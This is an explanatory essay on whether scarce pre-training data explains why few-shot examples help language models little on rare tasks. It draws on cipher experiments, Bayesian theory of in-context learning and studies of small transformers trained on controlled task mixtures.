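# Does low pre-training coverage explain why few-shot examples fail on rare tasks?

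## What the hypothesis claims and how it could be tested

In-context learning means that a language model adapts to a task using material in its prompt, with no change to the model itself. For example, a user might paste a few solved cases into a chatbot and ask it to solve another. This often works well, but on some rare tasks the solved cases hardly help. One explanation, the coverage hypothesis, is that the model's pre-training text contained too little of the task.

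### A prompt with two worked examples

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, a stage known as pre-training, which adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions. Whatever the model stores there is its in-weights knowledge. Later a user supplies a prompt and the model continues it, while the weights stay as they were. Here is a short prompt:

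```
uryyb = hello
jngre = water
oernq =
```

The right continuation is "bread". The cipher is rot-13, which moves every letter thirteen places along the alphabet. The two solved lines are demonstrations, or worked input-output examples. A few-shot prompt has a handful of demonstrations, a many-shot prompt has hundreds, and a zero-shot prompt has none and may contain only the instruction to decode rot-13. *A Survey on In-context Learning* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure as choosing the answer y that maximises f(y, C, x), where f is the model's score, x is the new question and C holds the instruction and the demonstrations. Only C changes between a zero-shot and a few-shot test.

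A model could reach "bread" in two ways. The first is task recognition. Forum users have long hidden spoilers in rot-13, so the model may have seen the cipher many times in pre-training and need the two pairs only to identify it. The second is task learning, in which the model infers from the pairs that every letter has shifted by the same distance and applies that rule to the new word. Both give the same answer here, but a model may not have seen a rarely used cipher often enough to recognize it, and would then have to learn the rule from the pairs.

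### From few-shot prompting to "task location"

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, made few-shot prompting a standard method. Brown and colleagues typically gave the model 10 to 100 demonstrations, as many as fit in its window of 2,048 tokens (word fragments). On the general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with a full prompt. The few-shot gain is the accuracy with demonstrations minus the zero-shot accuracy on the same test items, which is 6.9 points for the full prompt.

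Brown and colleagues left open what the demonstrations do. They described a spectrum from recognising a task seen in training to learning an entirely new skill, and thought GPT-3's position on it might vary by task. In their view, the ability to translate had to come from pre-training, while unscrambling words, or using a nonsense word after reading its definition, looked more like learning from the prompt.

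Reynolds and McDonell (2021) argued more firmly, in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, that the main function of few-shot examples is "task location in the model's existing space of learned tasks". This is the origin of the activation account, which holds that few-shot examples select or trigger abilities from pre-training and do not teach new ones. Using translation as their starting example, they reasoned that ten sentence pairs cannot teach anyone French, so the model must have learned it in pre-training. If so, some other prompt should elicit that ability just as well.

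Reynolds and McDonell compared two translation prompts on a mid-sized GPT-3 model, scoring the output with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. OpenAI's original prompt format scored 18.7 with no examples and 27.9 with ten. A simpler format, with only the labels "French:" and "English:", scored 33.3 with none and 33.4 with ten. Changing the format therefore reduced the gain from ten examples from 9.2 points to 0.1. In many of the zero-shot failures with the original format, the model had continued in French or printed blanks instead of translating. Reynolds and McDonell predicted that zero-shot and 64-shot scores would be close once such failures were removed, but they did not test this.

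The study is small and covers only one language pair, and OpenAI's published 64-shot score for that model size (38.3) was still higher than any score the bare format achieved. French is also among the best-covered foreign languages in pre-training data. The result is therefore decent evidence that demonstrations are replaceable when the model already has the ability to do a task, but it provides no evidence about tasks for which the model lacks that ability.

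Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) made the connection to rare tasks in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They found that random labels in the demonstrations barely lowered scores on standard tasks, and suggested that in-context learning may not work where the model has not already captured the link between input and answer. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) also concluded, from theory, that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it. Teaching material now presents the activation account as fact. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for example, says that the user's examples "activate the correct part" of the model's knowledge. This is premature. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2026) argues that in-context learning counts as learning in the mathematical sense, though it draws on prior knowledge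 as well as on the examples.

Prompts can also contain information other than demonstrations. *CL-bench* (2026) distinguishes examples that show the pattern of a task from context that supplies new knowledge, such as the rules of a fictional legal system. In translation, a dictionary in the prompt can provide vocabulary that ten sentence pairs cannot. The coverage hypothesis is about demonstrations, so evidence that a model can learn from a manual does not refute it.

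### Three claims under one name

Let c be the pre-training coverage of a task, meaning how much of the pre-training data bears on it. Write A₀(c) for zero-shot accuracy and Aₖ(c) for accuracy with k demonstrations, so that the few-shot gain is G(c) = Aₖ(c) − A₀(c). People who say that examples fail on rare tasks because of the training data may mean any of the following:

- The accuracy claim: A₀ is lower where coverage is low.
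- The gain claim: G is lower where coverage is low.
- The causal claim: low coverage itself makes G low, and not the difficulty, odd format or lack of feedback that often comes with it.

The accuracy claim can be true while the gain claim is false, as some invented scores make plain.

| Invented case | Common task, zero-shot → few-shot | Gain | Rare task, zero-shot → few-shot | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
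| Equal help | 70% → 80% | 10 | 30% → 40% | 10 |
| More help on the rare task | 70% → 80% | 10 | 30% → 55% | 25 |
| Almost no help on the rare task | 70% → 80% | 10 | 30% → 32% | 2 |

The accuracy claim holds in every row of the table, but the gain claim holds only in the last row. The table provides no evidence for or against the causal claim because it does not show how else the two tasks differ.

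Much of the evidence on rare tasks measures only accuracy. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) tested GPT-4 on decoding messages in all 25 shift ciphers. The model decoded at least half the messages correctly for each of the three shifts most common on the web (1, 3 and 13), but under 3% for every other shift. A shift of 2 is no more complex than a shift of 13, but it is about 60 times rarer. Each prompt named the shift and included one solved sentence, so one demonstration was not enough for high accuracy on the rare ciphers. But without zero-shot scores on the same sentences, we can't compare how much the demonstration helped on common and rare ciphers.

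Something like the second row does occur. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a method that writes a strategy for the model to follow, and on shift ciphers it improved accuracy most for the less common shifts. The method uses instructions rather than demonstrations, so this result counts against the gain claim only by analogy. A task can also be thoroughly covered and still show no gain. According to *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025), worked solutions no longer improve the reasoning of recent strong models and mostly align the format of their output. The gain may therefore be small at both ends of the scale, because examples have nothing to activate when coverage is very low and nothing left to add when it is very high. If so, a study that compares only two levels of coverage could find a difference in either direction.

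### What exactly is rare

"Rare" can apply to several parts of the same prompt, including its words and the facts it asks about. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a finding that models copy a sequence from the prompt less accurately when its tokens are uncommon, even though copying needs only pattern matching. Token frequency correlates with other properties, so the paper's own experiments match tokens for length. When the rare part is a fact, such as an obscure poet's birthday, the coverage hypothesis is almost trivially true, because examples of other people's birthdays don't supply the missing one.

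A task's notation may be rare even though the underlying problem is common, as with a routine sorting program in a language with few users. Or the whole task may be rare even though each skill it requires is common. Rot-2, for example, requires knowing the order of the alphabet, counting to two and some English. If demonstrations can prompt a model to combine skills it already has, it may still succeed at a task that is rare as a whole. GPT-4's results were discouraging, at least in 2023, when it scored 82% on rot-1 and 76% on rot-3 but 2% on rot-2.

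Each kind of rarity needs its own measure, and a count of matching text can mislead. When Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training data for runs of 13 words shared with their tests, they flagged over 90% of the examples in three reading-comprehension sets. In every overlap they inspected, the data contained the source passage but not the questions and answers, so the count was little evidence of how well the task itself was covered. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) note in *Why Larger Models Learn More* that the frequency of a natural task is also hard to count because its instances appear in many surface forms.

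### Other reasons for the examples to fail

Some tasks are rare because they are difficult. Sharma and Chopra (2026) make this point in *EsoLang-Bench* about esoteric programming languages, where scarce data and deliberately hard syntax compound each other. Shift ciphers are useful because their rarity and difficulty can vary separately. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) explains that the size of the shift sets the number of steps, while its popularity depends on history and convention. A task can also be a poor fit for the network's design. Even with few-shot examples, GPT-3 did little better than chance at judging whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, and Brown and colleagues suspected that its strictly left-to-right design was the cause.

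Tokenisation could also explain some failures. Models read fragments of text rather than letters, so a spelling task may fail because the letters are hard to recover. *Embers of Autoregression* tested this by having its two models spell 1,000 single-token words. Both scored above 99%, so tokenisation is unlikely to explain the failures on ciphers, though other tasks need their own check.

Few-shot examples may also fail because there are too few of them. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) tested models on invented maps with up to 32 demonstrations. Accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations before levelling off. A trial that stops at one or three could miss most of such a gain.

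The examples may also be poor. Dong and colleagues list the choice of examples, their order and the template as factors that affect scores. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new base model, longer worked solutions in the prompt generally raised scores on a mathematics test, but the developers dropped demonstrations for harder problems because demonstrations can limit the length of the model's reasoning. With the bare French–English format, adding a single demonstration cut the BLEU score from 33.3 to 27.6. A shortage of French in pre-training can't plausibly explain that drop, which apparently happened because the model read the example as part of a continuing story.

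Finally, the model may have had no chance to test its answer. A programmer working in an unfamiliar language can run the code, read the error message and try again. An ordinary few-shot prompt allows only one attempt, so failure may reflect the lack of feedback as much as the lack of training data.

### Floor effects and the ideal test

A floor effect occurs when scores are so close to zero that a test cannot show whether a treatment helped. Suppose a model must decode a 20-letter message and gets credit only if every letter is right, and that demonstrations raise its accuracy per letter from 50% to 80%, with independent errors. The chance of decoding the whole message correctly rises from 0.5²⁰, about one in a million, to 0.8²⁰, about 1.2%. On a test of 80 messages, the expected number of correct answers rises only from about zero to about one, even though the model has improved a great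 deal. This is a reason for caution with benchmarks such as EsoLang-Bench, which gives no partial credit and on which most scores are zero.

High scores can also hide an effect of task rarity. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, did about equally well on common and rare versions of five tasks. When they made the sorting task harder by using only words that begin with "i", o1 did much better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. On acronyms, o1 scored 100% for first letters and 99.9% for second letters, but it used far more tokens for second letters, the rare version.

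An ideal test would pre-train several copies of one model on the same corpus, changing only how many instances of an invented task it contains. The experimenters would then test every copy on the same items with no, a few and many demonstrations, keeping the prompt wording, tokenisation, example quality and access to feedback fixed. The scoring would give partial credit, keep results away from both 0% and 100%, and count non-attempts separately, as Reynolds and McDonell recommended. If G(high coverage) − G(low coverage) were clearly positive, and stayed so with an easier and a harder task, that would be good evidence for the causal claim.

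Huang and colleagues have carried out parts of this design. They inserted two new tasks into the pre-training of the open OLMo models, at frequencies from about a thousand instances per training batch down to one every ten batches. They measured whether the models learned the tasks, not how much demonstrations improved performance. Larger models learned at frequencies where smaller ones failed, so what counts as "low coverage" depends on model size.

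*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) includes the in-context test. It compares three versions of Llama3.2-3B on in-context sums of six to ten digits. One version has no extra training, one is further trained on 20,000 six-digit additions as separate samples, and one is further trained on the same additions joined into a single long text. But the extra training comes after ordinary pre-training, and the two further-trained versions differ in data format, not in the number of sums. Addition is also hardly a rare task for a model trained on web text.

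## What probability theory predicts for rare and absent tasks

No one has yet run that ideal test in full, but theory can predict how it should come out. The best-developed theory treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference, the standard way of revising probabilities in light of evidence. On this view, a rare task needs more demonstrations than a common one, but often only a handful more.

### Demonstrations as evidence about a hidden task

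Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, assumed that every pre-training document has a hidden concept that governs which words tend to follow which. In a short biography, for instance, a name is usually followed by a nationality and then an occupation. To predict such text well, a network must infer the concept from the opening words, and it can do the same with a prompt. If the prompt is "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was", the concept that best fits the first two lines makes "Polish" the likely next word.

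Write θ for a concept, or task. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each task once the prompt is known:

p(θ | prompt) ∝ p(θ) × p(prompt | θ)

The prior, p(θ), is the probability of the task before any prompt, which in this theory equals its share of the pre-training documents. It is the theory's version of pre-training coverage. The likelihood, p(prompt | θ), is the probability that the task would have produced exactly this prompt. The sign ∝ means "proportional to": multiply the two for every task, rescale the results so that they sum to one, and you have the posterior, p(θ | prompt). To answer a new question, an ideal predictor averages over the tasks and weights each task's answer by its posterior:

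p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | θ, prompt) × p(θ | prompt), summed over all θ

A language model does not have to carry out this calculation explicitly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the inference as "amortized", meaning that pre-training does the heavy computation once and the network then approximates the answers Bayes' rule would give. Those answers therefore depend on what was likely or unlikely under the pre-training mixture.

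### What rarity costs

With only two candidates, the right task and its closest rival, the rule takes a simpler form:

odds after n demonstrations = prior odds × rⁿ

Here r is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more likely each demonstration is under the right task than under the rival. If r is 4 and the rival is a thousand times as common, about five demonstrations make the two tasks equally probable, because 4⁵ is 1,024. If the rival is a million times as common, it takes about ten. The table shows the posterior probability of the right task in these cases.

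| Prior odds of the right task | Likelihood ratio | No demonstrations | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 4 | 50% | 99.9% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 4 | 0.1% | 50.6% | 99.9% | >99.9% |
| 1 to 1,000,000 | 4 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 51.2% | 99.9% |
| 1 to 1,000,000 | 1.1 | 0.0001% | 0.0002% | 0.0003% | 0.0004% |

In the last row, the two tasks become equally probable only after about 145 demonstrations. Making the task a thousand times rarer added five demonstrations to the number needed, while making each demonstration less informative added 135. Rarity alone should therefore slow recognition but not prevent it.

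This complicates the gain claim. Suppose that accuracy simply equals the posterior probability of the right task. Five demonstrations then add 50 points on the common task and 0.1 on the one-in-a-million task, as the coverage hypothesis would have it. But fifteen demonstrations add almost 100 points on the rare task and still only 50 on the common one, where the model had less to gain. The same model on the same two tasks would support the gain claim in a five-shot test and contradict it in a fifteen-shot test. (An instruction is evidence too, and a clear one would raise the zero-shot figures.)

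The proof by Xie and colleagues concerns the limit of infinitely many demonstrations, where the size of a non-zero prior no longer matters. Wies and colleagues gave the first guarantees for a finite number. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, then made the role of the prior explicit in a much more general setting, with unlimited tasks and with examples that may depend on one another. They measured how far the tasks favoured by the posterior lie from the true task, θ*, and showed that on average this distance is at most

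C × log(1/π(θ*)) / T

plus a remainder that hardly depends on the prior. T is the number of examples in the prompt, π(θ*) is the prior at the true task and C is a constant. Because the prior sits inside a logarithm, going from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles this term.

### What more demonstrations cannot fix

If the prior is zero, the posterior stays at zero however strong the evidence. Xie and colleagues excluded this case from their proof by assuming that the prompt's concept belongs to the pre-training family, but they also tested it experimentally. They trained small networks on 1,000 artificial documents, about 10 million tokens in all, generated from five concepts. On prompts from those concepts, accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations, which ranged up to 64. On prompts from five new concepts, in-context learning failed. Because the five training concepts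 were equally common, the experiment compares present tasks with absent ones and provides no evidence about rare ones.

The other obstacle is a rule that the model never learned well. In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang separate it from slow recognition. For a task with a non-zero prior, they prove that with enough demonstrations

| M − p* | ≤ β × e^(−αN) + ε

M is the probability the trained model gives to an answer, p* is the probability under the right task, and N is the number of demonstrations. The evidence rate, α, is the information each demonstration adds against the rival hardest to rule out. In the two-task example, α is the natural logarithm of r, which is about 1.39 when r is 4 and 0.095 when r is 1.1. The factor β includes everything that doesn't change with N, such as the prior. The error that remains because the trained network differs from the ideal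 predictor is ε.

More demonstrations shrink only the first part of the bound. A low prior enlarges β, which enough demonstrations can overcome. But scarce training data may also enlarge ε, since a network trained on only a handful of examples of a task may have learned its rule badly, and then no number of demonstrations is guaranteed to help. For example, a model can recognise at once that a prompt calls for translation into a little-used language and still lack the vocabulary to translate it. The causal claim depends most on how ε varies with coverage, which the bound does not specify. The bound does suggest a way to tell slow recognition from a badly learned rule. If recognition is slow, accuracy should stay low for a while and then climb steeply as demonstrations accumulate, whereas if the rule was badly learned, accuracy should level off early at a low score.

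Tong, Zeng and Zhang checked the role of α by training small networks to tell apart addition, subtraction and multiplication modulo 17, where numbers wrap round to 0 after 16. The pair (0, 0) gives 0 under all three rules, so it doesn't help identify the task. When three quarters of the demonstrations used this pair, an exact Bayesian calculation left 1.2% of the probability on the wrong tasks after 16 demonstrations. The trained networks still had an error of 28.7% after 16 demonstrations and 4.8% after 64. As the theory predicts, they improved with more demonstrations and with more informative ones, but far more slowly than the exact calculation. Even in this toy setting, the odds formula gives only the minimum number of demonstrations needed.

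In another test, Qwen3, a family of large language models, had to name the sport associated with a country. The largest model reached 20.2% accuracy with eight demonstrations that fitted several possible rules, and 60.2% with eight that pointed to one rule. Increasing the number of ambiguous demonstrations from two to eight did not improve accuracy. A companion task, naming a person associated with a company, fits the theory less well. The same model's accuracy on that task fell from 94.0% to 84.5% as the number of clear demonstrations rose from two to eight.

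### Retrieving a known task and learning a new one

So far, the demonstrations have only selected a task from a fixed list, as in the activation account. Lin and Lee (2024) showed in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* that the same Bayesian mathematics can also produce task learning. In their model, every task is a linear rule, y = w·x plus noise, and the pre-training tasks form clusters. For example, w might be near 1 in one cluster and near −1 in another, with a bell curve of probability around each centre.

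Demonstrations then change the posterior in two ways. They reweight the clusters, which amounts to picking out the familiar kind of task that fits best, and they shift the centre of each cluster towards the value of w that the demonstrations imply. Under mild assumptions, the reweighting dominates when there are few demonstrations, which Lin and Lee call task retrieval (also called task recognition). As demonstrations accumulate, the shift becomes the main effect and the prediction comes to depend almost entirely on the prompt.

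This learning is possible because a bell curve gives some probability to every value of w, so a rule that no training document used can still have a non-zero prior. Its posterior is zero only if the rule is outside the pre-training support, not merely absent from the training data. A trained network seems to acquire such a broad prior if it trained on enough different tasks, and otherwise to just memorise the tasks it saw. Experiments on small models have measured this threshold.

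Retrieval can also raise the error before further demonstrations lower it, because the first few may point to a common task that only resembles the right one. Lin and Lee call this early ascent. In their example, a one-shot prompt paired "What is the color of apple?" with its Korean translation, then asked the same about a banana. GPT-3.5 replied in Korean that bananas are yellow instead of translating the question. They offer the same explanation for GPT-3's results on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, where accuracy went from 76.2% with no demonstrations to 72.5% with one and 86.4% with a full prompt. On a rare task that resembles a common one, a one-shot test could therefore show a negative few-shot gain that a longer prompt would reverse.

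In the clearest case, GPT-4 was shown a biased form of addition, whose answers differ from the true sums. With two demonstrations, it gave the ordinary sum 66.1% of the time and the biased answer 4.1% of the time. With sixteen, it gave the biased answer 83.2% of the time. Anyone who had tested only two demonstrations would have concluded that GPT-4 cannot learn this rule from demonstrations. But the rule closely resembles addition, so the result provides little evidence about tasks that resemble nothing in the training data.

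### The trade-off over long tails

If learning a new task depends on the prior giving it some probability, the shape of the whole pre-training distribution matters. A heavy-tailed distribution gives unusual tasks more probability than a bell curve does. Azizian and Hasan calculated how this affects the term log(1/π(θ*))/T for a task far from the centre. The term grows with the square of the task's distance from the centre under a bell curve, but only with the logarithm of that distance under a Student's t-distribution, a standard heavy-tailed curve, so heavy tails make unusual tasks much easier to identify.

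Heavy tails also have a drawback. Another of Azizian and Hasan's theorems bounds the generalisation error, the gap between a network's error on the tasks it trained on and its error on fresh tasks from the same distribution. The bound gets worse as the tails get heavier, so the network needs more training tasks to perform reliably. Intuitively, a limited sample from a heavy-tailed distribution contains only a few of the unusual tasks, and those few are a poor guide to the rest.

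To test both effects, Azizian and Hasan trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on linear rules drawn from distributions with equal variance but different tails. With unlimited training tasks, light tails gave the lowest error on tasks near the centre, and heavy tails gave the lowest error on distant ones. With few training tasks, heavy tails lost their advantage on distant tasks. Heavy tails also helped far from the centre when the task was to predict the next value of a random process that drifts back towards its mean.

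For web text, this would mean that a long tail of unusual tasks helps a model recognise unusual tasks, provided that it trains on enough tasks to generalise. Azizian and Hasan suggest this, but their experiments are all numerical. They also inferred better task identification from lower prediction error instead of measuring the posterior directly.

### Unfamiliar instructions for a familiar task

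A task can be common while the instruction for it is rare. Tong, Zeng and Zhang give the example of a speaker of Indian English who asks a model to "revert" with some figures, meaning "reply". The model has mostly seen "revert" used for "undo" in code, so the instruction counts as evidence for the wrong task. How much harm this does depends on whether the unusual wording stays the same throughout the prompt.

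The odds formula shows why. Suppose an odd label makes the rival task 50 times likelier. If every demonstration uses that same label, it should count as a single piece of evidence, and with r at 4 about three extra demonstrations cancel it. If each demonstration instead has its own odd label, and each label makes the rival three times likelier, the effective ratio drops from 4 to 4/3, and the one-in-a-million task needs about 48 demonstrations instead of ten. If each label made the rival five times likelier, every further demonstration would make the one-in-a-million task less likely.

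Tong, Zeng and Zhang prove general versions of both results. For a consistent instruction that pre-training never paired with the task, the ideal predictor's error still falls exponentially, given an assumption about how the model extends its scores to unseen wording. For an inconsistent instruction, there is no guarantee unless the evidence from the demonstrations grows faster than the penalty from the labels.

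An experiment on Qwen3 compared the two cases using up to 50 demonstrations of three-digit addition. In one version, every sum had a multiplication sign in place of the plus sign. The model's probability for the correct digits was unstable at first but settled as demonstrations were added. In the other version, the wrong sign varied from one sum to the next, and the probabilities still fluctuated even with many demonstrations. This agrees with the theory, although the experiment used a single query and measured the stability of the probabilities more than the model's accuracy.

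### Reaching an absent task in steps

A zero prior rules out recognising a task as a whole, but a model may still be able to carry it out in parts. Tong, Zeng and Zhang consider a plan of K steps, each of which is a task with a non-zero prior. The model identifies and performs each step separately, using demonstrations that show the intermediate results. The total error is then at most the sum of the errors of the steps:

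total error ≤ Σ (β_k × e^(−α_k N) + ε_k), summed over the K steps

One poorly learned step can therefore ruin the result, and needless steps add to the risk.

A rot-2 message, for example, can be decoded by applying rot-1 decoding twice. GPT-4 decodes 82% of rot-1 messages correctly. If each pass matched that rate, the total error would be at most 18% + 18% = 36%, compared with 98% for decoding rot-2 directly. This estimate is optimistic, because the 82% is for messages that decode to ordinary English, while the first pass here would have to output text that is still in cipher.

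In a controlled version, small networks trained on three rules modulo 17: add 1, double, and subtract 3. Applied in that order, the rules turn x into 2x − 1, which was never a training task. When asked for 2x − 1 directly, the networks were wrong about 96% of the time, whether they saw one demonstration or 64. Random guessing would be wrong 94% of the time. When the networks followed the three known steps, their error fell from 45.6% with one demonstration to 0.8% with 64. When they followed a different three-step plan that gives the same result but starts with two unfamiliar steps, their error was between 86% and 91%. This last comparison shows that writing out intermediate steps does not help unless the model knows the steps.

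A similar test on seven-digit addition used a version of Llama3.2-3B with extra training on each step of one plan. That plan did better than direct prediction, while a plan whose steps had received no extra training did worse.

In all these tests, the experimenters supplied the plan. Ordinary demonstrations show only an input and a final output, so a few-shot prompt brings this benefit only if the model works out the steps itself. Separate experiments with altered demonstrations provide evidence for the structured task hypothesis, which holds that models do combine known tasks in this way.

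### Where real models may depart from the theory

Most of these results describe an ideal predictor that fits the pre-training distribution exactly. That assumption is weakest for rare tasks. A task that supplies one document in a million contributes roughly a millionth of the training loss, so a network can get it badly wrong with almost no effect on its average loss. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) found that a transformer's predictions matched the ideal ones almost exactly after enough pre-training, but this was on simple numerical tasks, and the remaining gap depended on the amount of pre-training data. Model size also matters. Xie and colleagues trained two networks, with 12 and 16 layers, that predicted held-out text equally well but had in-context accuracies of 81% and 85%, a difference that a theory based only on the training data cannot explain.

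Real text also doesn't come with a list of tasks. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that the hidden variable in a trained model is implicit, so researchers don't know or control it. There may be no sharp line between a present task and an absent one. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) treats the difference as a matter of degree. Its error bound has an extra term that depends on the distance between the pre-training tasks and the test tasks.

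The odds formula also assumes that every demonstration adds new evidence, but five near-copies of one example add little more than the first. Prompts also differ from ordinary documents, which rarely jump from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi". To prove their main theorem, Xie and colleagues had to assume that the information within each demonstration outweighs the confusion caused by such jumps. Longer demonstrations meet this condition more easily.

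Finally, nobody can observe whether a task's prior is zero. Developers seldom release their full training data, and even a complete search would show only that the task was missing from one finite sample, as Tong, Zeng and Zhang acknowledge. In theory, no number of demonstrations can overcome a prior of zero, but a task with a prior of one in a billion becomes as probable as its rival after only about 15 demonstrations if each has a likelihood ratio of 4. A five-shot test would show the same near-total failure in both cases.

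## Small models trained on controlled mixtures of tasks

Researchers can't look up a task's prior in web text, but they can set it to exactly zero when they generate the training data themselves. Several groups have done this with small transformers trained from scratch on artificial tasks. Their models often learned unseen tasks from examples in the prompt, provided the training data had included enough different tasks of the same kind.

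### New regression tasks

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) used linear rules, y = w·x plus noise, as Lin and Lee did. Each task has its own w, a list of eight weights, and each input x is a list of eight random numbers. The model isn't given w. It reads up to 16 input–answer pairs made with the same w and predicts each answer from the pairs before it.

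For each model, the experimenters drew M tasks from a bell curve and trained only on those, using each equally often. They then tested the model on freshly drawn tasks, whose pre-training coverage was therefore zero. They compared its predictions with two estimators. The first is the best possible predictor for someone who knows the M training tasks and believes there are no others. It averages the training tasks, giving each one a weight that depends on how well it fits the examples:

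weight of task i ∝ exp(−(sum of squared errors of task i) / 2σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise. The second estimator is ridge regression, which is the best predictor if w can be anything the bell curve allows:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

The rows of X are the example inputs, y lists their answers and I is the identity matrix.

The two estimators can give very different answers even when there is only a single weight. Suppose the training tasks were w = 1 and w = −1, the new task is w = 0.5, and σ² is 0.25. After one example with x = 2 and y = 1, the memorising estimator assigns practically all the probability to w = 1, the closer of the two training tasks. More examples only increase that probability, so its predictions stay twice as large as they should be. Ridge regression estimates w as 2/4.25, or about 0.47, after the same example, and as 0.49 after three such examples.

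The main model had eight layers and trained on about 128 million sequences regardless of the number of tasks, so adding tasks meant less training on each.

| Training tasks | Sequences per task | Performance on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4,000,000 | Same as the memorising estimator |
| 1,024 | 125,000 | Better than the memorising estimator, worse than ridge regression |
| 32,768 | about 3,900 | Same as ridge regression |

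From the first row to the last, training on each task fell about a thousandfold and coverage of the tested tasks stayed at zero, yet performance on those tasks improved from poor to about as good as possible.

Raventós and colleagues located the threshold by training longer on the same tasks. Extra training made the model more like the memorising estimator with up to 16,384 tasks, and more like ridge regression with 32,768 or more. For a smaller model with four layers, the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) had already found that 10,000 training tasks were enough for a transformer to handle new tasks in 20 dimensions. Predicting with the closest of those 10,000 tasks would have given an error of about 0.5, while the transformer's error was around 0.02 after 20 examples.

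This is hard to reconcile with the Bayesian account, in which a task with a prior of zero keeps a posterior of zero. The memorising estimator is the ideal predictor for the training data. Above the threshold, the network does better on new tasks because it departs from that estimator, which also makes its training loss slightly higher. A blurred memory of the training tasks doesn't fully explain this, because the transformer still did better when Raventós and colleagues gave the memorising estimator a small bell curve around each task, with the best possible width.

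The threshold also rose slowly with task complexity, from roughly 16,000 tasks for eight weights to 33,000 for 16 and 66,000 for 32. The number needed to fill the space of possible tasks grows much faster, exponentially with the number of weights. So the training tasks don't have to include a near-copy of every task that might come up.

### Why variety discourages memorisation

Memorising the training tasks always gives a lower training loss, yet networks sometimes learn a general method such as ridge regression instead. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. A list of memorised tasks gets longer with every task, while a general method stays the same size. If training favours simple solutions, a network should learn the general method when there are many tasks, or when it has not yet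 trained long enough for the lower loss to outweigh the extra complexity.

Networks used the same two strategies in regression, classification and a game of guessing the mix of colours in an urn. A formula with three fitted constants predicted their outputs almost perfectly throughout training. It also accounts for why a network trained on an intermediate number of tasks first learns the general method and later loses it as training continues.

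*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) adds that there may be two separate limits. Memorising takes longer with more tasks, while the general method takes about the same time to form, so greater variety favours the general method. Above a second, higher threshold, the network probably lacks the capacity to store all the tasks. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) uses a simplified model that can be analysed mathematically. The model's error on new tasks rose during training with 10 training tasks and fell steadily with 100.

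Below the threshold, more training on the same few tasks makes a model better at those tasks and worse at new ones. A larger corpus therefore might not make few-shot prompting more useful on rare tasks.

### Rare characters and the Zipf distribution

All the training tasks in the regression experiments were equally common, but Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) varied frequency directly in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They used Omniglot, which contains 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Each training sequence has eight labelled images followed by a ninth for the model to label. Every character keeps the same label throughout training, so the model can either memorise the labels or look for a matching image in the sequence.

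Two tests measured these abilities separately. In the test of in-weights knowledge, the final character did not appear among the eight examples, so the model had to recall its label from training. A random guess would be right about once in 1,600 times. In the test of in-context learning, the prompt had four examples each of two characters the model had never seen, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned to them at random. Guessing between the two labels would be right half the time.

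In-context learning needed two properties in the data. One was burstiness, meaning that an item tends to appear several times close together, as a surname does in a news story. In a bursty sequence, the final character had already appeared three times among the examples. The other was a large number of classes, each of them rare. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the images, improved in-context learning and weakened memory for the labels. Giving each character several possible labels and adding more variation between drawings of the same character also helped, and both make memorising harder.

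Natural language mixes common words with a long tail of rare ones. To imitate this, Chan, Santoro and colleagues used a Zipf distribution, in which the class of rank k has a frequency proportional to 1/k^α. When α is 0, all classes are equally common. When α is 1 and there are 12,800 classes, the ten most common make up about 29% of the data and the rarest about one item in 128,000. At α = 0, the models learned in context but did not memorize labels, and when the distribution was very skewed, they lost the ability to learn in context. They did well at both only near α = 1. Word frequencies in many languages also have an exponent of about 1, although the best value for training may well depend on the set-up.

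At every value of α, the models identified rare characters from memory no better than chance, even though they had trained on them. In-context learning worked even on characters that were absent from training, and in the experiments with equally common classes it was only slightly better on characters from the training set. This result supports the accuracy claim and goes against the gain claim, because examples helped most where the model's memory was worst. It doesn't measure the few-shot gain, because the memory and in-context tests have different labels and different chance levels.

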